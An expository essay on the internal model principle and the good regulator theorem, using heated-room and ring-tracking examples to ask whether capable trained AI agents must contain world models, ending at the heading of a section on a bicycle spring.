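# The internal model principle as a template for selection theorems about AI

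## Regulators, trained agents and what it means to be forced to contain a model

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a result in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes on target. According to the principle, a regulator that holds its error at exactly zero while the system it controls changes must contain a copy of the dynamics behind the disturbances. AI researchers have since asked more broadly whether a trained system that does its job well under many different conditions must contain a model of its world, or only may contain one.

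Whether good performance requires a model or only permits one matters to anyone who wants to understand a capable AI system by looking inside it. If a model is required, the system must contain one. Otherwise, a search may not find a model, and that would not show that the system is weak.

Part of the difficulty is the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that people apply it loosely to predictive models of dynamics, to learned simulators, and to models that generate future observations and actions together. A broad working definition is information in a system that suffices to predict how its environment responds to actions, but what suffices depends on what is being predicted. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a representation good enough to decide whether a drawer opens can leave out texture but has to include the possibility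 of a latch, and it may be no use for estimating forces. The paper therefore asks anyone who describes a world model to give its tolerance, its horizon (how far ahead it predicts) and the set of questions it has to answer. Two theorems that both force a system to contain "a world model" can force very different things, depending on how each specifies these three properties.

### A thermostat and a robot that opens drawers

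A thermostat illustrates the parts into which control theorists divide the world. The room is the plant, the system being controlled. The thermostat and its heater are the controller, or regulator. The exosystem is the outside process that generates disturbances, such as changes in the weather, and targets, such as the temperature the occupants choose. The thermostat works by feedback. It measures the room's temperature and switches the heater on or off according to the error, which is the difference between that temperature and the target. Success usually means keeping the temperature within a band. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 °C to 25 °C as its example. The width of the band is the tolerance, and exact regulation means a tolerance of zero.

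A cheap thermostat is little more than a sensor and a switch. It contains nothing like a weather forecast or a description of the walls, but it still keeps the room within the set temperature range as long as the heater is strong enough.

Suppose engineers train a robot arm to open drawers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network to produce a policy, a rule that turns what the robot has observed so far, and any goal it receives, into actions. The policy corresponds to the controller, and the environment corresponds to the plant and exosystem together. Altair (2024) notes in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* that the two settings are identical or at least analogous.

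The usual measure of failure for such an agent is regret, its shortfall from the best achievable performance. If the best possible policy would open 96 drawers in 100 and the trained one opens 90, its regret is 6 drawers in 100, or a sixteenth of the best score. Control theorists often ask for zero error, but nobody expects zero regret from a trained network. A theorem that depends on perfect success may therefore not hold for an imperfect agent.

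Engineers sometimes build a world model into a learned agent on purpose. In Dyna, a 1991 design described in *Physical AI*, the agent learns a model and then practises on experience that the model generates. In "model-free" agents, training shapes the policy directly, without a separate component for prediction. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), evidence is growing that model-free agents learn implicit world models anyway. Experiments on a handful of agents can't settle whether they had to learn them.

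### Selection theorems

One way to approach the question is to prove something about every system that performs well enough. In *Selection Theorems*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) named this kind of result and set out a research programme for it. He defines a selection theorem as a result about what sort of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a machine learning model or competition for profit. By "what sort of agent" he means the agent's high-level components, the inputs and outputs that pass between them, and how these relate to the underlying physical or computational system. For world models, he wants to know whether the agent has one, what data structure can represent it, and how it corresponds to the world.

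A selection theorem can describe a property that all the best performers share, without mentioning selection. The rest of the argument is that a process which rewards performance will tend to produce systems with that property. Coherence theorems, an older family of results in decision theory, take this form. They show that any strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Wentworth lists them as selection theorems, along with a 1970 result called the good regulator theorem, and says that the existing theorems have holes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) still uses the term "selection theorems" in its subtitle.

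The programme is motivated by the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which Scott Garrabrant raised in a short post in 2019, according to the history in *Agent structure problem*. Altair calls a system's behaviour agent-like if it steers the world somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and more agent-like the more specific the target. In Altair's account, an agent-like structure has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and some representation of values used to choose among those results.

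Without further conditions, the implication is false, and Altair gives two simple counterexamples. A policy of following the left wall always reaches the end of a maze without loops, even though it uses no map or plan. And for any policy, there is a giant look-up table that behaves identically by listing an action for every possible sequence of observations. He suggests excluding the wall-follower by using a more diverse class of environments. To exclude the table, he suggests limiting the length of a policy's description, since the number of rows grows exponentially with time, or requiring robustness, since any finite table will lack the rows for some larger class of environments.

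The internal model principle also gets its force from robustness, a condition that people easily leave out. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) discussed a version of the conjecture that Thomas Kwa had posted with a $5,000 bounty. Its premise was a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that the premise needed the word "robustly". His example was a thermostat that keeps a room at its temperature even while a hostile human civilisation tries to cool it down, which a simple sensor and switch could not do for long. Wentworth agreed that he had meant to include robustness all along and corrected the post.

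### Sufficient, necessary, used

Arguments about world models often slide between three claims, and evidence for any one of them can leave the others untouched.

Engineers claim that a model is *sufficient* for good behaviour, meaning that a system with an accurate model and a way to plan with it will do well. Most of the success of agents with built-in models is evidence for this claim. But a model helps only if the system can use it fast enough. Alex Flint pointed out in the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post that he could install a very general algorithm for modelling and planning on his computer and connect it to sensors and motors, and it would do nothing of interest because it would be far too slow.

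The claim that a model is *necessary* covers every system that meets some standard of performance, including systems that no engineer would think of building. One counterexample is enough to refute it. Establishing it takes a theorem, because any number of successful planning robots would still leave other systems unchecked.

Whether a model is *used* is a question about one particular system. The system uses the model if its behaviour depends on it, so that altering the model would change the behaviour to match. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, wants something like this in the definition of a model. On his account, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its actions.

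A proof that a system must contain a model usually doesn't show that the system uses it, because many such proofs establish only that the system behaves as if it consulted a model. For his version of the problem, Wentworth gives "zero credit" to results that show only behavioural equivalence, and he names the good regulator theorem as one of them. He wants a subsystem that takes in observations, answers queries from a search process and exchanges information with the rest of the agent only through that interface.

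A construction in Flint's comments shows how hard this may be to get. The agent starts with some plan and draws a number of candidate world models. It scores each by how well it fits the data, then adjusts the plan a little in the direction each candidate favours, giving more weight to those that score better. It repeats this with fresh candidates. By standard convergence results, the plan should end up where it would have if the agent had first worked out a probability for every possible world and then planned. Yet the computer's memory never holds the agent's overall picture of the world. It is debatable whether this agent lacks a model, because candidate models do pass through memory and the scoring rule carries a lot of information, but an inspector would not find a stored one. Flint concedes that his version generally needs more computation, and says he would be very interested in a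 proof that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. This suggests that a premise about efficiency might give the result where a premise about performance can't.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) had already set out to show, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that good control requires a model. Designers of regulators had regarded model-making as one option among many. Conant and Ashby hoped the result would assure an engineer planning airport traffic control that building a model would be useful, and give students of the brain the basis for a "theoretical neurology". Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts over 1,700 citations of the paper, and Thobani collects examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics in which it is cited as proof that a good controller needs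 an internal model.

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z = ψ(R, S) the outcome, where ψ is a fixed function. The state is random, with a fixed probability distribution p(S). A regulator is a rule p(R | S) that gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

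Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action R is a deterministic function h of the state S. The regulator is a "model" only in the sense that anyone who knows h and the current state can work out what it will do.

The proof first shows that, in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator takes lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that some lead to outcome *a* and others to outcome *b*, where *a* is at least as probable overall as *b*. Shifting some probability from the actions that lead to *b* to those that lead to *a* would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which would lower its entropy. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already minimizes that entropy. The choice among the actions taken in a state therefore doesn't affect the outcome, so one can keep a single action for each state and drop the rest. The result is a mapping from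 states to actions that is just as successful and, in Conant and Ashby's sense, simpler.

A small example shows how little this delivers. Imagine a deep cellar that hardly responds to the weather. Cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and each day the regulator does one of three things, with these results for the temperature:

| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cellar alone | right | right | right |
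| Open the vent | too cold | right | too warm |
| Run the heater | right | too warm | too warm |

A regulator might leave the cellar alone on mild and hot days but toss a coin on cold days to decide whether to open the vent. The temperature is then right with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. The first step of the proof removes the coin toss. The improved regulator leaves the cellar alone every day, so the temperature is always right and the entropy is zero. No regulator can do better. Because its action is a deterministic, in fact constant, function of the weather, this regulator is a model of the weather by the theorem's definition, even though its actions reveal nothing about the weather.

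Two other regulators also keep this cellar at the right temperature every day. One runs the heater on cold days, opens the vent on mild days and does nothing on hot days, so its actions reveal the weather completely (about 1.58 bits). The other does nothing on cold and hot days, and on mild days it tosses a coin to decide whether to open the vent. An open vent then means the day is mild, so the actions carry about 0.32 bits of information about the weather. Conant and Ashby would class this second regulator as unnecessarily complex because of the coin toss, and would not count it as a model. Their criterion therefore admits a regulator that carries no information about the system but excludes one that carries some.

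Thobani uses golf as an example. If the green slopes so that every putt ends up in the hole, the simplest good regulator holds the putter at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. Harwood also thinks it makes no sense to call a constant regulator a model, and prefers to treat the theorem as a neat fact about random variables and entropy.

The title also refers to every good regulator, but the proof covers only the simplest ones. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the theorem that some optimal regulators are not models, and say that all of these are unnecessarily complex. This is a serious limitation for applying the result to trained systems, because a process that rewards only performance does not favor removing harmless noise. Thobani adds that a noise-free regulator could take more work to build than a noisy one, in which case "simplest" is the wrong word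 for it.

Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. Without the first row of the cellar table, the regulator must either open the vent or run the heater. Always running the heater then leaves the cellar too warm two days in three, yet it ties for the lowest possible entropy with a regulator that gets the temperature right two days in three.

Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator respond directly to the state S, so a regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model. Even on a generous reading, he argues, they showed only that the regulator is equivalent to one that reconstructs the state and then acts on it. The post also gives a repaired theorem, in which a regulator that must carry information forward, and is penalized for how much it carries, has to store a model.

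For a comparison with the internal model principle, the most important limitation of the good regulator theorem is that it assumes a fixed probability distribution over states. Conant and Ashby allow for slow drift in p(S) and remark that the mapping h will then change to suit. Harwood says in passing that the best regulator is the same for every distribution, but Conant and Ashby are right that it can change. Suppose that a room always ends up too cold on cold days and too warm on hot days, and that on mild days the regulator can choose only between those two outcomes. Entropy is lowest when mild days get whichever outcome is already more common, so the best action on a mild day depends on whether cold days outnumber hot ones. A good regulator in this sense fits one distribution, and someone has to refit it when the distribution changes, whereas the internal model principle concerns a controller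 that must keep working without refitting after the plant changes.

The two results also treat feedback differently. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from regulators that respond to the error it produces. A cow's brain responds to error when it triggers more heat after the blood cools, whereas sensors in the skin detect the cold air itself and allow a response before any error occurs. Conant and Ashby call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because, they argue, it must always leave some variation in the outcome, and they concentrate on regulators that respond to the cause. An ordinary thermostat responds to error, as do the controllers of the internal model principle, which nevertheless bring their error to zero in the long run.

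Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines and pick out a set of good joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the pair never leaves once it has entered. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur alongside it in that collection, and call the list the agent's belief. Updating consistently means that after any action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the reading allow. For example, an observer could read a thermostat's "heater on" state as the belief that the room is in the part of the target temperature band where more heating is safe.

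The theorem holds for all good regulators, without the extra assumptions Conant and Ashby made in 1970. However, the beliefs it assigns depend partly on the observer, who chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which collection of states to use. The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has a single internal state, so the theorem assigns it one belief that never changes, and this counts as a model. Virgo and colleagues place a detective at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. They draw no lesson for designers, whereas Conant and Ashby told designers to begin by building a model.

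### Five questions to ask of any such result

A theorem can show that a system must contain a meaningful model only if it requires something that neither a constant action nor a passive object such as a doorstop could achieve. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces attempts to prove such theorems from Conant and Ashby to recent work on agents that keep their regret low when someone intervenes on their environment, or that can reach many different goals within one environment. These results differ in both their premises and their conclusions. Five questions help show the differences, and the good regulator theorem is the first example.

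1. What varies? It could be the disturbance, the plant, the rules of the environment or the goal. In the good regulator theorem only the state of the system varies, with fixed probabilities.
2. Does the system receive word of the change? A change is announced if the system gets a description of it, and unannounced if the system must cope with it or detect it unaided. Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the state directly, the most generous kind of announcement.
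3. How much error still counts as success? Their tolerance is zero, in the sense that any entropy above the minimum disqualifies a regulator.
4. What must the model describe? It might be the dynamics of the disturbances, the effects of actions or the causes behind the data. Here the action need only be some function of the state, and since a constant function will do, the model need not describe anything.
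5. Where does the model sit? Possible places include a separate component, the agent's memory, the weights of a network, and an observer's description of the behaviour. Conant and Ashby's "model" is the rule from states to actions taken as a whole, and their proof has no bearing on what goes on inside the regulator.

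## A linear regulator that must hold zero error while its plant changes

Conant and Ashby don't require a regulator to cope with changes in the system, so a constant action can count as a good regulator. The internal model principle adds that requirement. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear regulator can bring its error to zero despite small changes in the plant only if it feeds back the quantity it regulates and its feedback loop contains a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics behind the targets and disturbances. In a linear system, effects add and scale, so doubling every input doubles every output. A room with one heater shows why the theorem holds.

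### Four controllers for one room

Let x be the temperature of the room, measured from the temperature outdoors, and suppose that

dx/dt = −a x + b u + d.

Here a is the rate at which heat leaks out, u is the command to the heater, b is the heater's strength and d is a constant disturbance, such as a draught (negative) or sunshine (positive). The target r is also constant, and the error is e = r − x. Initially, a = b = r = 1 and d = 0.

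When the temperature has settled, dx/dt is zero. The room can settle exactly on target only if the heater receives the command

u* = (a r − d)/b,

which is 1 for these numbers.

A *proportional* controller sets u = k e. The error then settles at 1/(1 + k), which is 0.1 when k = 9. It can't settle at zero, because zero error would turn the heater off. Raising k shrinks the error without removing it. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), engineers understood this tradeoff between error and gain (k) by the 1930s, thanks to research at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Feedback alone needs high gain to make the error small, but feedback combined with an internal model removes the error at moderate gain.

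A *precomputed* controller supplies the missing command in advance. It sets u = 9e + N r, with N = a/b = 1, and the error settles at

e = ((a − bN) r − d)/(a + 9b).

This error is zero in the original room. Suppose someone leaves a window ajar and *a* drifts to 1.1. The numerator becomes 0.1 and the denominator 10.1, so an error of about 0.0099 returns and persists.

An *integral* controller keeps a running total of past error. It sets dz/dt = 9e and u = 9e + z. If the loop settles, then dz/dt = 0, and so e = 0. This holds whatever the values of a, b and d, and the loop settles for all positive a and b. With the window ajar, z rises from 1 to 1.1. The error rises to about 0.0084, then falls below 0.0001 within five units of time.

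The table gives the settled error for these three controllers and for a fourth that always sends the command 1. Each column after the first changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Controller | Original room | a = 1.1 | b = 0.9 | d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, u = 1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Proportional, u = 9e | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| Precomputed, u = 9e + r | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
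| Integral, u = 9e + z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Command that gives zero error* | *1* | *1.1* | *1.11* | *1.2* |

### Why every successful controller has an integrator

The table shows that an integrator is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, one has to consider every linear controller.

We first consider controllers whose only input is the error e. The vector z now stands for all the quantities such a controller stores. The controller's equations are dz/dt = F z + G e and u = H z + K e, where F, G, H and K are fixed matrices.

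1. Suppose that the loop has settled at zero error. The terms in e vanish, leaving dz/dt = F z and u = H z. The controller receives no input and runs freely.
2. The heater still has to receive u*, which is not zero. A proportional controller stores nothing, so with no input its output is zero and the room cools.
3. The value of u* depends on the target, the disturbance, a and b. A designer who builds in the constant 1 gets the right command for one combination of these. A controller that succeeds for all of them must be able to produce any constant in a range while running freely, and the stored z must determine which one.
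4. The free motion of a linear system is a combination of terms that grow, decay, oscillate or stay constant, according to the eigenvalues of F. A non-zero constant can appear only if one of the eigenvalues is zero. Some stored quantity then stays exactly where it is whenever the error is zero, which is how an integrator behaves.

The exosystem that generates constant signals has the equation dw/dt = 0, and each starting value of w gives a different constant. At zero error, the integral controller has the same equation, dz/dt = 0, and in this sense it contains a model of the exosystem.

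*Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same condition for nonlinear plants. When the error is the only measurement, the controller must generate the whole steady command while its input is zero.

This argument does not cover the precomputed controller, because that controller also reads the target r. Adding this input to the general controller adds a term M r to dz/dt and a term N r to u. Suppose the controller has no integrator, so F has no zero eigenvalue. At steady state with zero error, 0 = F z + M r, so z is a fixed multiple of r, and so is the command u. But holding the room at r with d = 0 requires u = (a/b) r, and a/b changes when the window opens. A controller without an integrator can therefore hold zero error for at most one value of a/b.

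The same reasoning shows that the controller needs feedback. If it reads the target but not the temperature, it sends the same commands in the original room and the draughty one, and those commands can't be right for both.

Wonham splits the principle into two assertions. The first is that perfect regulation by error feedback implies an internal model. In the example, this holds even if the room never changes, because the target may be any constant. The second is that if perfect regulation survives changes in the parameters, the controller must use error feedback and contain an internal model. The second assertion is more interesting for selection theorems because its premise is about performance and assumes nothing about how the controller is wired.

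### One fixed controller for all nearby plants

Structural stability, the condition in the second assertion, depends on the order of its quantifiers:

*There is one controller such that, for every plant close enough to the original, the error goes to zero.*

Reversing the order gives a much weaker condition, that for every plant some controller brings the error to zero. Precomputed controllers satisfy this condition, since an engineer who knows a and b can set N = a/b. If the plant never changes, one such controller holds zero error for every constant target without an integrator.

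The plant's changes must also be unannounced. If the controller received the new values of a and b, it could reset N and return to zero error, again without an integrator. It would then need the rule N = a/b, which is a fact about the plant, instead of a model of the exosystem.

*Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (Paunonen, 2015) gives a modern version of the condition for a class of systems that includes heat flow through a solid body. The controller must make the closed loop stable and the error vanish. With the same controller, the error must still vanish after any admissible change to the plant that leaves the loop stable. Paunonen proves that, for plants with finitely many outputs, a stabilising controller meets this condition if and only if it contains the internal model.

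A controller that doesn't have to tolerate changes in the plant can be smaller. In *Approximate Robust Output Regulation of Boundary Control Systems*, Humaloja, Kurula and Paunonen (2017) construct a minimal controller that regulates the original plant, and note that because of its reduced size it is not guaranteed to be robust.

Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, stresses that Francis and Wonham let the plant vary but "most definitely not the controller". The integral controller shows why, since it holds the error at zero only if it integrates exactly. If its running total leaks slightly, so that dz/dt = −0.01z + 9e, the error in the original room settles at about 0.0011, the same as under a proportional controller with k = 909.

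Sontag also explains that the theorem needs some condition beyond regulation itself, because a system whose output is zero whatever its input regulates perfectly and contains no model of anything. He replaces structural stability with a condition he calls signal detection, meaning roughly that the output must react to sudden changes in the input. This condition suits biology, where an experimenter can't easily check whether a cell would still adapt after arbitrary rewiring. In a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a chemical in its surroundings, for example, the total concentration of receptors is an integrator.

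Sontag's theorem does not divide the system into a plant and a controller, so its internal model can be anywhere in the system. With the precomputed controller, the original room follows dx/dt = −x + 9e + r, which is the same as dx/dt = 10e because r − x = e. The room's temperature therefore integrates the error, although the controller contains no integrator. When a drifts to 1.1, the equation becomes dx/dt = 10e − 0.1x, and the integrator leaks. Perfect regulation of the original room thus relied on an integrator in the plant, which a small change to the plant could spoil. Structural stability requires the model to be in the controller, the one part of the loop that stays fixed.

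### A target that oscillates

An integrator is the right model only for constant signals. If the target is r = sin t, the proportional controller leaves an error that oscillates with amplitude 0.14, and the integral controller's error is only slightly smaller, with amplitude 0.11.

For the room to follow this target exactly, the heater must receive the command (cos t + a sin t)/b. A change in a or b alters the amplitude and timing of the command but not its frequency. When a goes from 1 to 1.1, for instance, the amplitude rises from 1.41 to 1.49. The controller therefore needs to be able to produce any sine wave of that one frequency while it runs freely. One that can is

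dz₁/dt = z₂ + 9e, dz₂/dt = −z₁, u = 9e + z₁.

At zero error, the regulator's first two equations become dz₁/dt = z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₁, the same equations as those of the exosystem that generates the target. The error goes to zero in the original room, the draughty one, and any other room with positive a and b.

Control engineers usually make the necessity argument with transfer functions, which turn differential equations into algebra in a variable s. The room has the transfer function b/(s + a). Write the controller's as n(s)/m(s), where n and m are polynomials with no common factor. For a target sin ωt, the transform of the error (starting from rest) is

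E(s) = [(s + a) m(s)] / [(s + a) m(s) + b n(s)] × ω/(s² + ω²).

The factor s² + ω² in the last denominator represents an oscillation that never dies away. Since the loop is stable, the other denominator contributes only terms that decay. The error can vanish only if s² + ω² cancels against something in the numerator. It can't cancel against s + a, so it must be a factor of m(s). This means the controller must have a pole at the target's frequency.

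With another plant, the cancellation could come from outside the controller. A frictionless mass on a spring has transfer function b/(s² + p), where p depends on the spring's stiffness, so s² + p replaces s + a in the formula. If p equals ω², the plant supplies the pole, and a stabilising controller with no oscillator can track the target perfectly. If the spring then stiffens slightly, p changes, the two factors no longer cancel, and an oscillating error appears whose size is roughly proportional to the difference between p and ω². A pole in the controller would stay at ω even when the spring's stiffness changed.

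### How many copies the controller needs

The word "reduplicated" in Francis and Wonham's statement matters when the plant has more than one regulated output. In the classical form of the principle, as Humaloja and colleagues state it, a plant with p regulated outputs needs a controller with p independent copies of the exosystem's dynamics.

Suppose two rooms share one constant target r, so that a single equation, dw/dt = 0, still generates the target for both. The heaters need the commands (a₁/b₁) r and (a₂/b₂) r. Suppose also that one integrator adds up both errors and sends the same total to both heaters, alongside separate proportional control with k = 9. If a₁ drifts to 1.1 while the other room stays the same, the loop settles with the two errors adding up to zero. The leakier room is 0.005 too cold and the other is 0.005 too warm. Because the two ratios can change independently, the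 controller has to store two numbers to keep both errors at zero.

If both rooms always changed in exactly the same way, however, the single integrator would work. Paunonen similarly designs controllers for a predefined class of perturbations, with an internal model that can be strictly smaller than the full set of p copies. How much structure the theorem requires in a controller therefore depends on how freely the plant may vary. A similar dependence is worth looking for in results about AI, where the range of training environments could correspond to the class of perturbations.

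At the other extreme, some plants have infinitely many outputs, such as the velocity at every point along the edge of a vibrating membrane. Exact robust regulation then requires an infinite-dimensional controller, so Humaloja and colleagues instead use a finite-dimensional one that keeps the error small.

### The controller copies the exosystem and not the plant

None of these controllers contains a model of the room. After the window opens, the integrator settles at z = 1.1, but a heat leak 10% faster, a heater about 9% weaker and a draught of d = −0.1 all lead to that value. We therefore can't tell from z what happened, or how quickly the temperature would respond to a burst of heat. The principle's internal model lacks this information, which a world model in the broad sense would have to contain.

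The designer does use some knowledge of the plant. If the heater were wired backwards, so that b was negative, the integral controller would drive the temperature away from the target. But many designs can keep the loop stable. For plants that are already stable, Paunonen gives a controller whose only stored quantities are those of the internal model. Another of his controllers includes an observer, which estimates the plant's state. Both meet the structural stability condition, so that condition doesn't require a controller to estimate the plant's state.

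The exosystem need not be a physical object either. Wonham called it a "convenient fiction", as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. There may be no device that obeys dw/dt = 0. The equation describes a class of signals, and the controller reproduces that class.

This also limits the guarantee. If the target oscillates 10% faster, as sin 1.1t, while the room stays the same, the controller with the built-in oscillator leaves an error of amplitude 0.03. Wonham's treatment also allows the exosystem's parameters to vary, but only in ways that shift it to a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics, so the sine wave's amplitude or phase may change but its frequency may not. Bin and colleagues state that the linear regulators of the 1970s can't deal with uncertainty in the exosystem. Control theorists have developed adaptive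 methods for that case since the mid-1990s.

The separation between exosystem and plant also depends on linearity. Suppose the room loses heat faster than in proportion to its temperature, so the plant equation has an extra term −c x³. To follow sin t, the heater must now also supply (c/b) sin³ t, and sin³ t equals (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4. The command therefore contains an oscillation at three times the frequency of the target. The exosystem never produces this oscillation, so a controller that copied only the exosystem would omit it. Bin and colleagues credit Huang and Lin with recognising that the internal model of a nonlinear regulator should reproduce the solution of equations that involve the plant and exosystem together. The internal model in a nonlinear problem must therefore reflect some features of the plant, but only those that affect the steady command.

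### Comparison with the good regulator theorem

Virgo and colleagues describe the internal model principle as control theory's continuation of Conant and Ashby's idea. The two conclusions sound alike, but they rest on different premises, and the difference determines whether a trivial regulator can satisfy them.

In a fixed room with a fixed target, the constant command u = 1 holds the error at zero, but opening the window leaves an error of 0.091. The robustness requirement therefore rules out a constant regulator. It does so even for a plant like the deep cellar, which hardly responds to the weather, because Paunonen's admissible changes include changes in how the disturbance enters the plant. The regulator would also have to hold zero error with the cellar door propped open.

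Francis and Wonham also use "model" in a much more specific sense than Conant and Ashby. For Conant and Ashby, a model is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, so a look-up table with one row per state qualifies. For Francis and Wonham, a controller contains a model if its own equations include enough copies of the exosystem's equations, which an engineer can check from the matrix F. A look-up table with no memory fails this check for both constant and oscillating signals because it has no dynamics. Francis and Wonham's theorem covers every linear controller that meets the condition, however much else it contains, whereas Conant and Ashby's covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

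The controller also uses its model. With z frozen at 1, the integral controller would send u = 9e + 1, the same signal as the precomputed controller when r = 1, and the error of 0.0099 would return in the draughty room. For linear regulators, then, the internal model is necessary, sufficient if the loop is stable, and used by the controller. The good regulator theorem does not establish all three.

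The variation that Conant and Ashby criticized in control by error appears here only temporarily. The error reaches 0.0084 before the integral controller corrects it. The internal model principle concerns only the regulator's long-run error, so this temporary error doesn't count against the regulator.

### Answers to the five questions

1. *What varies?* The parameters of the plant vary slightly and in every direction. The exosystem's starting state may vary too, which changes the size and timing of its signals, but its dynamics stay fixed.
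2. *Does the system receive word of the change?* No. The controller gets no description of the new plant and has only the error to go on.
3. *How much error still counts as success?* None in the long run. Temporary errors don't count against the controller.
4. *What must the model describe?* It must reproduce the dynamics of the exosystem, with one copy for each regulated output. It need not describe the plant.
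5. *Where does the model sit?* It sits inside the feedback loop, in the equations for the controller's stored quantities.

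## The abstract internal model theorem, and a rock and a bicycle said to satisfy it

Francis and Wonham's theorem covers only linear regulators, and trained neural networks are not linear. Wonham (1976) removed that limit in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* by proving a version for abstract automata, which are systems described only by a set of states and a rule for moving between them. His 2018 note restates the result using only sets and functions. In this form the theorem applies to a very wide range of systems, which critics argue includes a rock and a bicycle.

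### The theorem in plain steps

Time passes in steps and nothing is random. Let X be the set of all joint states of the exosystem, controller and plant, and let α be the rule that turns each joint state into the next. The exosystem follows its own rule, α_E, and the controller and plant don't affect it. K is the set of good joint states, usually those with zero error.

Wonham's theorem has four premises.

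1. *Internal stability.* Each exosystem state has one joint state that goes with it, and the system ends up among these matched states from every starting point.
2. *Perfect regulation.* The matched states are all good.
3. *Error feedback.* While the joint state is good, the controller is autonomous, meaning that its next state depends only on its current one.
4. *Detectability.* Someone who knows the rules and watches only the controller can work out which matched state the system started in.

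Let m(e) be the controller's state when the system has settled and the exosystem is in state e. The theorem concludes that m is one-to-one, and that the controller has a rule α_C with

α_C(m(e)) = m(α_E(e)).

Moving the exosystem forward one step and then looking up the matching controller state gives the same result as looking up the controller state first and then moving it forward by the controller's own rule. Anyone who watches the controller can therefore tell what the exosystem is doing and what it will do next.

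The proof takes the rule α_C from premise 3. If two exosystem states went with the same controller state, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases, because its current state determines the next one. A watcher could then never tell the two cases apart, which contradicts premise 4.

A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood's explanation of the theorem, said the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right", and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the premises when they do their job. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether real controllers satisfy its premises.

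### Following a target round a ring

A ring has N squares, numbered 0 to N − 1. A target moves forward one square at each step, returning to square 0 after square N − 1. An agent has to stay on the target's square. At each step, the agent moves forward one square if it is on the target's square and waits otherwise. If N = 5, the target starts on square 3 and the agent starts on square 1, the target reaches the agent after three steps and they move together from then on.

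All four premises hold. The agent never waits more than N − 1 steps. In the good states, where both are on the same square, the agent's next square depends only on its current one, and its position determines the target's. So m(e) = e, and α_C moves the agent forward one square, which is also the target's rule, so the agent doesn't need to observe the target after catching it.

A trailer on a rigid hitch, put in place of the agent, also satisfies the formal premises. Wherever the trailer starts, the hitch pulls it onto the target's square at the next step and keeps it there. In the good states, the trailer's current square determines its next one, which is all that Wonham's formula for premise 3 requires. His verbal description is stricter. It says that the controller is "externally driven" only when the state has left the good set, but the target drives the trailer all the time.

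If the target began to move backwards, the agent would keep losing it, but the trailer, which contains no rule for the target's motion, would stay with it.

### What happened to robustness

None of the four premises involves a change in the plant. The linear theorem relied on structural stability, the condition that one fixed controller succeeds for all nearby plants. The abstract theorem instead assumes that the controller is autonomous. *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984), which extends the result to smooth nonlinear systems, makes the same substitution. Its premises are an error-driven controller, perfect tracking in the limit and an observability condition.

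Wonham reintroduces robustness for his second assertion, that robust regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model. He adds parameters for the exosystem, controller and plant, and requires stability, regulation and detectability for every value. He also assumes "rich" perturbation, meaning that changes in the parameters can take the exosystem and the plant through all their states while the controller's settled state stays the same. The controller's next state is the same in every case, so it can depend only on the controller's current state. This proves the autonomy that was previously assumed, and the internal model follows as before.

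In the heated room, for example, the integrator's total may be 1.1 because the room is leakier or the target is higher, and in either case it must stay at 1.1.

Rich perturbation, however, is a very demanding assumption. The ring agent fails it, because when the error is zero, the agent's square determines the target's. The objections below concern the four-premise version, which has no robustness requirement.

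### The bicycle spring

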